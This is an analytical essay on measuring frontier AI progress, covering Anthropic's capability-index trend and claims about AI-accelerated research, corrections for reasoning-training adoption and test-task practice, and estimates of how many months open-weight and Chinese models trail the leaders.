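The distances for the last three models are rough, and come from extending the old line from Mythos Preview at 13.6 points a year. The scores come from different cards, and Anthropic refits the index for each card, so small differences between rows mean little. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 benchmarks instead of the usual 25. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on that smaller set.

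Mythos 5 was above the old line by about as much as Mythos Preview was. If the bend had been the start of a faster trend, Mythos 5 should have been further above. Anthropic therefore describes the change as a single upward shift, after which its models continued to improve at the old rate. Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points in about two months, or about 14 points a year, which closely matches that rate. The match is partly luck, since each score has an interval of roughly 4 points either side.

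METR, which tested Mythos 5 before release, reached a similar view using a different method. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and considered the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", as Anthropic quotes it. METR also said that it couldn't use those tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and that it relied on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

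Opus 5 is harder to interpret. Earlier Opus models stayed on the old trend line, while the Mythos models were above it. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the newsletter writer thezvi took Opus 4.7's position as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the line because it was larger. Moving to a larger class of model would raise the line once without changing its slope, and Mythos 5 seemed to fit that pattern. But Opus 5 is also above the line. Anthropic may have found a way to get the same ability from its smaller class, or Opus 5 may be larger than its predecessors. Outsiders can't tell which without the compute figures.

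Anthropic doesn't take Opus 5's score as evidence of a further change in slope, but calls the picture "not conclusive". It leaves Opus 5 out of the slope ratio because its score, though nominally the highest so far, is statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. Including it would hardly make the trend look faster, since the gain over Mythos 5 was only 0.8 points in six weeks.

### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

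A change in slope doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic gives four reasons to think AI assistance did not double its pace of progress in the period before Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's most direct reason is that it traced the gains it could identify to particular advances by human researchers. The people involved confirmed in interviews with the company that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic concedes that this is the reason it can least substantiate in public, because the advances are commercially sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more detail.

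It also points out that Mythos Preview's score can't show how much the model will speed up later work, because any AI assistance that went into building it came from earlier models. This is correct, but it doesn't count against the idea that those earlier models had already accelerated progress.

The third reason concerns productivity. In an informal, voluntary poll, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic argues that the overall speed-up in progress is below 2 because progress also depends on compute for testing ideas, and that reaching 2 would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

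That conclusion depends heavily on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If the pace of progress is proportional to a fixed power of productivity, then needing a 40-fold productivity gain to double the pace implies a power of about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.3. If the power were 0.4, the same gain would speed it up by a factor of 1.7, and less than a sixfold gain would double it. Outsiders can't determine from the card which of the two powers is right.

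Finally, Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own and found they were overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admits to some selection bias, because it followed up claims of success but not cases where people might have overlooked the model's contribution.

The later models add some support to all this, since a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next would probably have pushed Mythos 5 further from the line. Anthropic also says, for both Mythos 5 and Opus 5, that its internal measures show no sustained doubling due to AI, though it publishes only part of those measures, for competitive reasons.

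### What the public scores show

Anthropic says anyone can reproduce its method from public benchmark scores, and doing so with Epoch's data takes a few minutes. A line through Anthropic's record-setting models from October 2024 to Opus 4.6 rises 14.3 ECI points a year. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are both within 0.1 points of the extended line. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, is 4.4 points above it, and Opus 5 is 1.7 points above. The pattern Anthropic describes therefore also appears in Epoch's scores, but the shift is smaller, especially for Opus 5.

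The jump isn't statistically significant, however. The line is fitted to seven models with a scatter of 1.6 points, and Fable 5 falls inside the 95 percent prediction interval for one new model in June 2026, which extends 5.4 points either side. Fable 5 was also close to Epoch AI's frontier trend, which predicted 162.0 for a record-setting model on its release date. It scored 162.5. The jump brought Anthropic level with the trend that OpenAI's models had already set.

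The width of that prediction interval also limits how well Anthropic can use the test to rule out acceleration. If its pace had doubled just after Opus 4.6, its models would have gained an extra 14 points a year, or only about 2.4 points after two months. Anthropic would have had its faster research process for nearly five months before a typical model scored above the interval. It could probably detect a change sooner than the public because it has more benchmarks and can test models before release, but it works with a similarly small number of models.

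Anthropic's index, the AECI, still can't be compared directly with other developers' public scores on the ECI. Both indexes set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and their recent scores are misleadingly close. Opus 5 scores 162.1 on the AECI and 161.6 on the ECI, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 on the ECI. Subtracting Sol's ECI score from Opus 5's AECI score would give Anthropic a lead of 1 point, twice its 0.5-point lead on the ECI.

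The AECI and the ECI differ by more than a constant offset. Anthropic fits the AECI mainly to internal benchmarks, which other developers' models mostly haven't taken. Only a few shared models and tests connect the two halves of its data, so Anthropic warns against direct comparison. Its staff may also have worked on the skills those internal benchmarks test, which would make its slope steeper on the AECI than on tests it didn't choose. And a point on one index may not be the same size as a point on the other, so Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 AECI points a year can't be compared with the frontier's 14 ECI points a year.

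The slope ratio doesn't depend on the size of a point on the index, so if OpenAI and Google published ratios from their own internal indexes, outsiders could at least compare how much each company had sped up relative to its own past. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all need to use breakpoints the same distance from their newest models, because Anthropic's ratio more than doubles when the breakpoint moves by one release.

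## Allowing for changes in post-training

Fitting a straight line to a developer's scores assumes that the developer keeps improving in much the same way. A change in post-training can break that assumption in a single release. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic followed within six months, so any series of their scores that spans those months mixes models from before and after the change.

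### A jump, a faster pace or a shift between subjects

Suppose Alder has been gaining 10 points a year when it changes its post-training. The new method might lift every later model by 8 points but leave the pace at 10 points a year. It might instead raise the pace, say to 18 points a year. Or it might shift gains between subjects, so that mathematics improves by 14 points a year and writing by 6, where both used to improve by 10. An index that weights the two subjects equally would still rise by 10 points a year. One that gives mathematics three-quarters of the weight would rise by 12, making Alder seem to have sped up.

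One release after the change isn't enough to distinguish a one-off jump from a faster pace. Suppose Alder's last model before the change scored 130 and the next one, six months later, scores 143. The old pace of 10 points a year accounts for 5 of the 13 points. If the other 8 are a one-off gain, the following model should score 148 after another six months. If the pace has instead risen to 26 points a year, it should score 156.

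Additional releases help less when the analyst has to fit two lines instead of one. With eight releases three months apart, four before the change and four after, and a scatter of 2 points, a jump has to be larger than about 8 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. A change in slope has to be larger than about 14 points a year. The test would therefore usually miss a doubling of a developer's pace from 10 to 20 points a year.

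A one-off gain can also be spread over several releases. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, OpenAI's o1-mini scores 136.6 and o1, released three months later, scores 142.7. That is a pace of 23 points a year, which OpenAI did not sustain. It was probably still making the first easy gains from a new method.

### Early and late adopters

In the next example, Alder and Birch both improve by 10 points a year, release a model every three months, and get a one-time gain of 8 points from adopting reasoning training. Alder adopts it in month 3 and Birch nine months later.

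| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 130 | 140.5 | 143 | 145.5 | 148 | 150.5 |
| Birch | 130 | 132.5 | 135 | 137.5 | 148 | 150.5 |

Between months 3 and 15, Alder gained 10 points and Birch gained 18. Fitting a line gives Birch an even higher rate of 19.6 points a year, because a jump well inside a series steepens the line more than a jump at the end. In the first nine months, however, Alder gained 15.5 points and Birch gained 7.5. Birch did improve more in the later window, but its 18-point gain is wrong as a forecast because Birch can't adopt the same method twice.

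The same thing happened with real developers. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 7.6 points above the best GPT-4o of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five months after o1-mini, scored 7.5 above Anthropic's previous best. The table shows how much each company's best public score rose over three one-year windows, using Epoch's scores:

| Window | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 to 1 September 2025 | 21.0 | 14.4 |
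| 1 October 2024 to 1 October 2025 | 13.4 | 16.9 |
| 1 March 2025 to 1 March 2026 | 13.6 | 13.2 |

Moving the window by a month reverses the order of the two companies, because o1-mini came out on 12 September. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two days before the second window closed, added 2.5 points to Anthropic's figure, but the order would have reversed even without it. In the last window, which starts after both companies had adopted reasoning training, their figures are almost equal.

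Starting the window after the last adoption is the simplest correction, though it throws away data. The alternative is to add the change to the equation:

score = a + b × t + J × R + c × R × (t − t₀)

Here *t* is the date, *t₀* is the date of the developer's first reasoning model, and *R* is 0 before that model and 1 from then on. *J* is the one-off gain and *c* is the lasting change in slope. With only a handful of releases, an analyst usually has to set *c* to zero and so assume that the gain was a one-off. The adoption date should come from the developer's announcements, because an analyst who infers it from the scores will tend to put the jump wherever they rose most. Even an announced date can be debatable. Google's first reasoning model in the data, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored only 1.0 point above its previous best, and the large gain came two months later with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

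### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

For the field as a whole there are enough models to ask whether *c* is really zero. Epoch AI did this in its April 2026 study of acceleration. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of its own from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each:

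| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | level and pace can both change |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet | at most one change of pace, at a date the fit selects |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | pace rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | pace rises steadily |
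| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | pace rises, how fast depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | score becomes infinite at t₀ |

A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted scores that were not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early data only (up to June 2024 for the ECI), compared its predictions with the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It measured error as the root mean square, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores. Before seeing the results, Epoch chose errors over the following six months as its main test.

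Epoch repeated the comparison with individual observations left out to see whether the best-performing curve changed. It also counted as a best performer any curve that beat the overall best in at least 5 percent of these repeats. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

The reasoning split performed best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others, so progress in the field seems to have both jumped and sped up. But several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The choice between these fits affects forecasts, because two lines imply a steady pace from now on, while an exponential implies a pace that keeps rising.

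Agreement among three of the four measures is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measures share many of the same models and the ECI itself includes mathematics benchmarks. Epoch chose its candidate curves knowing when reasoning models had arrived, and testing on later data doesn't remove that advantage.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Epoch suggests that this is because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch also acknowledges that the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a real change. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically. If Epoch's explanation is right,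 models began improving faster on tasks that were easy to train for, and a comparison that relies on those subjects will favor whichever developer trained for them most recently.

Epoch's later update, with data to August 2026, puts the pace at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Its two fitted lines roughly separate the one-off jump from the faster pace. When OpenAI released o1-mini, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for the others. That gap then grew by nearly 8 points a year, so after about seven months the faster pace had added more to it than the initial jump.

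I would not credit all of that to reasoning training.

Models without reasoning training were also improving faster. The best of them gained 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then 11 points a year to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Choosing the dividing point after seeing the scores exaggerates the contrast. But Epoch separately estimates that the frontier began to rise faster in April 2024, five months before o1-mini. More compute or better data may have contributed.

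The ratio of 14 to 6 also doesn't apply to any one developer. Measured from the first model to the last in each period, OpenAI's best score rose by 2 points a year from GPT-4 to the last GPT-4o before o1-mini, then by almost 16 a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's rose by 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 16 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5. OpenAI sped up nearly eightfold and Anthropic by a factor of 1.4, but their later rates are almost the same. The speedups differ mostly because OpenAI's score had been nearly flat in the earlier period, while Anthropic was catching up.

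### Anthropic's rise on FrontierMath

Anthropic's recent mathematics results show how steep a gain in one subject can look. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and that Fable 5, released six and a half months later, scored 88 percent. Over the same period, Anthropic's ECI rose by 12.5 points, or about eleven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, which is fast but far less steep than the ninefold increase on Tier 4.

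It would be easy to conclude that Anthropic had found a special method for mathematics. Other developers' models suggest otherwise. The table adds the Tier 4 scores on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* page and the ECI scores from the September data:

| Model | ECI | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | below 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 32% |
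| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 88% |

The two columns put the models in the same order, whoever made them. A logistic curve through the last five has a difficulty of about 157 and a steepness of about 0.4, roughly twice that of ARC-AGI, and it predicts 5 percent for Opus 4.5. So Anthropic's models did about as well on Tier 4 as one would expect of any developer's models at the same general level. Most of the spectacular rise comes from the benchmark's steepness. (The check is slightly circular if FrontierMath results feed into the ECI.)

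That still doesn't explain why the Tier 4 curve is so steep. The test may be narrow, or every leading developer may have aimed its post-training at hard mathematics in the same months, which would produce the same curve. Six models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The figures are also imperfect because Epoch replaced the benchmark with a second version in 2026. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's posts, says the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Opus 4.5's result probably comes from the old version, in which case part of the rise comes from the corrections. But Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 both have scores on the new version, and between them the score rose from 32 to 88 percent in 54 days, while ECI rose by 6.6 points.

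OpenAI may also have an advantage on this test, because it paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the old version, with their solutions. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved across two runs were among the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen, so there was no sign that access had helped.

The safeguards that pass some of Fable 5's prompts to Opus 4.8 can distort a subject profile too. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100 percent. A tester who didn't notice would have recorded Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's, and might have concluded that Anthropic had prioritized mathematics over programming.

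### Training for the test task

A steep gain may also mean that a model has had more practice at the kind of question in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination because the model doesn't have to see the actual test questions. A developer might add question-and-answer material to pre-training, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues don't regard this as cheating, but they show that it can badly distort comparisons.

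They took 56 open base models of known training compute and tested them on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention such practices from about then, and fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance level + α × (log of compute above a threshold) + θ × N

*N* is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

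Then they gave every model the same extra training before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, so the newer models' advantage shrank and was no longer significant on either test.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers trained only some of the older models on the task data. Those models gained an advantage similar to the newer models', and training all the older models equally removed it. The second used ARC and HellaSwag, two tests normally scored by which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the text. Newer models had no advantage in that format, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers should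 have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice.

The correction also changed comparisons between developers. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 for their compute, but after equal preparation neither family had an advantage. The average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and the apparent progress in performance per unit of compute since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Qwen's original scores reflected a real advantage for customers who wanted mathematics answers, but a rival could match them with a modest amount of extra training, so they were a poor guide to who would improve faster the following year.

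*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later extended the method by giving 61 models equal preparation for each of 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks ranked two models in the same order about 76 percent of the time before preparation and about 88 percent afterwards (reported as a rise in Kendall's τ from 0.52 to 0.76). Some of the differences between developers' subject profiles may therefore reflect uneven practice. However, none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

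Wang and Heckel (2026) applied the idea to reasoning in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Their method first trains a model on a single problem with a known answer. It then trains the model on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, using reinforcement learning to reward agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math and models that various groups had made by training it further. In published scores, the further-trained 7-billion-parameter models beat their base model by an average of 27 percentage points, but this lead almost vanished when all the models received the same preparation.

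The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a much stronger model and kept its advantage. This makes the result easier to reconcile with Epoch's. Wang and Heckel's models are small, and many of the recipes they tested mainly brought out abilities the base model already had. A leading developer that keeps adding new problems and more reinforcement learning could still improve for years. But Wang and Heckel's result suggests that an early gain from reasoning training is largely a one-off that others can copy.

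Outsiders can seldom make this correction for the models people most want to compare, because it requires changing a model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't easily allow this, and that many benchmarks no longer come with training data. Where a provider does offer fine-tuning, customers can't see exactly what the process does, so they can't be sure that two companies' models got the same preparation. Outsiders also can't inspect the original training data to work out which models had the most preparation. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that without access to this data, outsiders can't even measure its overlap with the tests.

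A weaker check needs only ordinary API access. A tester can rewrite a benchmark's questions in an unfamiliar format, as with ARC and HellaSwag, and see whose scores fall most. If Alder's score drops by 3 percentage points and Birch's by 12, more of Birch's original score probably came from practice with the original format.

### Several releases from one pre-trained model

Pre-training a large model takes far longer and usually costs more than another round of post-training, so developers often get several releases out of one base model. DeepSeek has said that it built four of its releases on the same one:

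| Release | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | 24 March 2025 | 137.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 |

DeepSeek's best score rose by 8.9 points in five months with no new pre-training, a pace of 21 points a year. But 6.6 of those points came in the first 25 days, when DeepSeek introduced reasoning training. The pace from R1 to its update was about 6 points a year. Extrapolating from the full five months would therefore have mistaken a one-time gain for a lasting one.

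Even without a new method, two developers that improve equally fast over the long run can appear to improve at different rates if they are at different points in their base-model cycles. Suppose each releases a model every six months. A new base model adds 6 points, the next round of post-training adds 4, the one after that adds 2, and then the cycle repeats. Both developers average 8 points a year. But a one-year window contains only two releases, so it shows a gain of 10 points if it includes the 6 and the 4, and 6 points if it includes the 4 and the 2.

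Outsiders can often check whether downloadable models share a base by comparing their parameters. The base may belong to another company. DeepSeek used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math to make the R1-Distill model that Wang and Heckel tested, so part of that model's score reflects Alibaba's pre-training.

For closed models, people rely on clues to judge whether two releases share a base model. One is the knowledge cut-off, the date after which a model knows little about the world. Two releases with the same cut-off may well share a base, but so may two with different cut-offs, because a developer can move the date forward by continuing to train an old base on newer text. Another clue is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which outsiders can study by counting how many tokens the API charges for a given passage. Changing the tokenizer usually requires a lot of retraining, so a new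 one is decent evidence of a new base. An unchanged tokenizer is little evidence of a shared base, because developers reuse tokenizers.

Price and speed are clues to a model's size, though a developer can change either without changing the model. Two models released a few weeks apart are unlikely to come from consecutive pre-training runs, but they could come from overlapping ones. Some testers ask about obscure facts, which a model learns mostly in pre-training. If two models answer the same questions correctly and miss the same ones, they probably share a base model, provided neither used web search.

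These clues are stronger together than separately, but they rarely establish whether releases share a base model. An analyst can group the releases that seem to share one and calculate each developer's slope twice, once with every release and once with only the best from each group. If the developers rank differently in the two calculations, the comparison depends on a guess about which releases share a base model.

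## Measuring how many months one developer trails another

Measuring a lag requires only one release from the developer that is behind and a dated history of the one in front, while measuring a slope requires several releases from each. Policy arguments also tend to use months. Dario Amodei has argued that how far democracies can slow AI development depends on the size of American companies' lead over Chinese ones. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The size of the present lead is also unclear, partly because people calculate it differently.

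### Lag and converted gap

The lag is the time between one developer reaching a score and another reaching the same score. Many people instead divide the score gap on a given day by the rate at which the frontier score is rising. The result is also in months, but it is better to call it a converted gap. If Birch is 5 points behind Alder and the frontier rises 15 points a year, the converted gap is 5/15 of a year, or 4 months.

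Suppose Alder has a model at 140 on 1 January and one at 150 on 1 September, which is a pace of 15 points a year. Birch releases a model that scores 145 on 1 September. The lag depends on when Alder passed through 145:

| Date Alder reached 145 | Lag | Converted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 7 months | 4 months |
| 1 May | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1 July | 2 months | 4 months |

The lag equals the score gap divided by Alder's average rate of improvement since it reached Birch's score. The converted gap uses Alder's long-run rate instead, so the two agree only when Alder has been improving at its long-run rate since then.

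Lewis's objection to the size of an ECI point doesn't affect the lag, because the lag compares the two developers at the same score. But when the leader's score has barely risen for some time, a small change in the follower's score can change the lag by months. In the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's scores, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, has 146.5 points. OpenAI's o3, released seven and a half months earlier, has 147.3. One more point would have put DeepSeek-V3.2 above both o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The lag would then have been measured from GPT-5's release in August, and would have been less than four months. The converted gap would have changed by only 0.8 months.

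A developer's measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts back from each new open-weight model's release to the first closed model that scored at least as high on the Intelligence Index. Between releases, a follower's lag grows by a month every month. If Birch releases a model every six months and each is 4 months behind on its first day, the lag climbs from 4 months to 10 before the next release, and its daily average is 7. Both 4 and 7 are correct, but an analyst shouldn't compare one developer's release-day lag with another's average lag.

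### Why the months swing at every release

In early 2026, one analyst calculated converted gaps for eight developers by comparing each developer's best ECI score with a straight-line frontier trend of about 15 points a year. The table gives the smallest and largest values since spring 2024. A negative value means the developer's best model was above the trend line.

| Developer | Smallest, in months | Largest, in months |
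|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

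Anthropic's shortest and longest lags both come from the month it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They differ by 5.9 months, which corresponds to about 7.4 points, almost exactly what that model added to Anthropic's best score. Measuring the day after the release instead of the day before would have changed the description of Anthropic from a distant follower to a close rival.

Meta's 19.5-month lag was still growing when the table ended. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which has 155.1 points in Epoch AI's May edition. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was then 2.6 points higher, which converts to a gap of two months. Meta's lag was also about two months, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had passed Muse Spark's score on 5 February. Muse Spark therefore removed most of a lag that had taken well over a year to build up.

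The leader's releases move the figure in the other direction. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee counted 17 changes in the top place on the ECI between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. GPT-4 had stayed there for about a year, and the longest stay since then was just over three months, by o1.

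These are changes of model, so they include cases where OpenAI replaced its own best model. OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting models in Epoch's data from September 2024 to August 2026, so at most six of the 12 changes among them moved the lead from one company to another.

Because a new leader appears every seven weeks, a follower's position depends heavily on the day it is measured. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points. Converted to time, the gap grew from about five months to more than six. Ranks are even more sensitive to timing. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 fell from third on the Intelligence Index in July 2026 to ninth by September because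 several American companies had released new models. Averaging over several changes of leader gives a steadier figure than measuring on any single day.

### Open-weight models against closed ones

Epoch AI uses this kind of average to measure how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. In October 2025, it put the average gap since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 ECI points. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months and 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points.

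At 15 points a year, 8 points takes 6.4 months, which is longer than Epoch AI's average lag of four months. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The open-weight model counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of Epoch AI's resampled versions of the index. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

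Under this rule, noisier scores make the measured lag shorter. If the typical error in the gap between two models is 2 points, an open-weight model can be 3.3 points behind and still count as level, which shortens the lag by about 2.6 months. If the error is 4 points, the model can be 6.6 points behind, which shortens the lag by more than five months. New models with few test results could therefore seem to catch up sooner than they do.

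A rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The older figure is an average over nearly three years, while the newer one covers only five months, so a handful of open-weight releases determine it. During those five months, the gap varied between about 6 and 9.5 points.

The measured gap also depends on the index used. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* runs a similar calculation on the ECI because its author finds the Intelligence Index too crude, and the resulting graph is noticeably different from one based on that index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one of Epoch's narrower tests, on assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, in which open-weight models trail by about seven months.

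Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is not quite the same as comparing countries, although most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. OpenAI has released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. A country's lag also depends on whichever of its developers has the best model at the time, so China's lag can be short even if every Chinese developer spends most of the year further behind.

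### The government estimates

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models themselves. Both tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* each name the older American models that performed about as well. Together with other claims about GLM-5.2, they give six estimates of one model's lag:

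| Basis | Comparable model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

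All six use much the same definition, so most of the spread comes from the choice of tests.

A developer can appear less far behind when it chooses the benchmarks, as an earlier case shows. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. It matched Opus 4.6 on public tests, scoring 90 percent to 91 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 97 to 92 on a mock AIME. But it trailed Opus 4.6 on private tests, scoring 44 percent to 60 on PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another language, and 46 to 63 on private puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

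CAISI's figure is the more convincing of the two. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. *How far behind are open models* finds a similar pattern across open models, whose gap with closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The paper warns that some private testers rent open models from hosting companies that may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap, but CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled.

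CAISI's overall estimate of the lag was eight months in May and six in July, its latest. The May figure is for DeepSeek and the July figure is for Z.ai, so the change doesn't show that DeepSeek was catching up. The tests also changed. Abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek had done poorly, made up a fifth of the weight in May, and the July assessment lists no benchmark for it.

AISI summarises its results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as a lag of 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But V4 Pro's lag must be longer than seven months on the simulated network attacks. It got less far in them than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cybersecurity frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

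A short lag in months can also mean a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 from February, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity ability that AISI had seen. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known browser flaw into a working attack, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent, GPT-5.5 at 41 and Mythos Preview at 57. A developer that has just reached the February level still has to make the whole April jump. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. That would fit a developer that hasn't yet made the jump, though the tests aren't the same as AISI's.

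Kimi K3 produced the widest disagreement about the lag. When it came out on 16 July, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the Intelligence Index. Fable 5 had been public for 37 days, so the lag was about five weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the usual belief in a six-to-eight-month lag, as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

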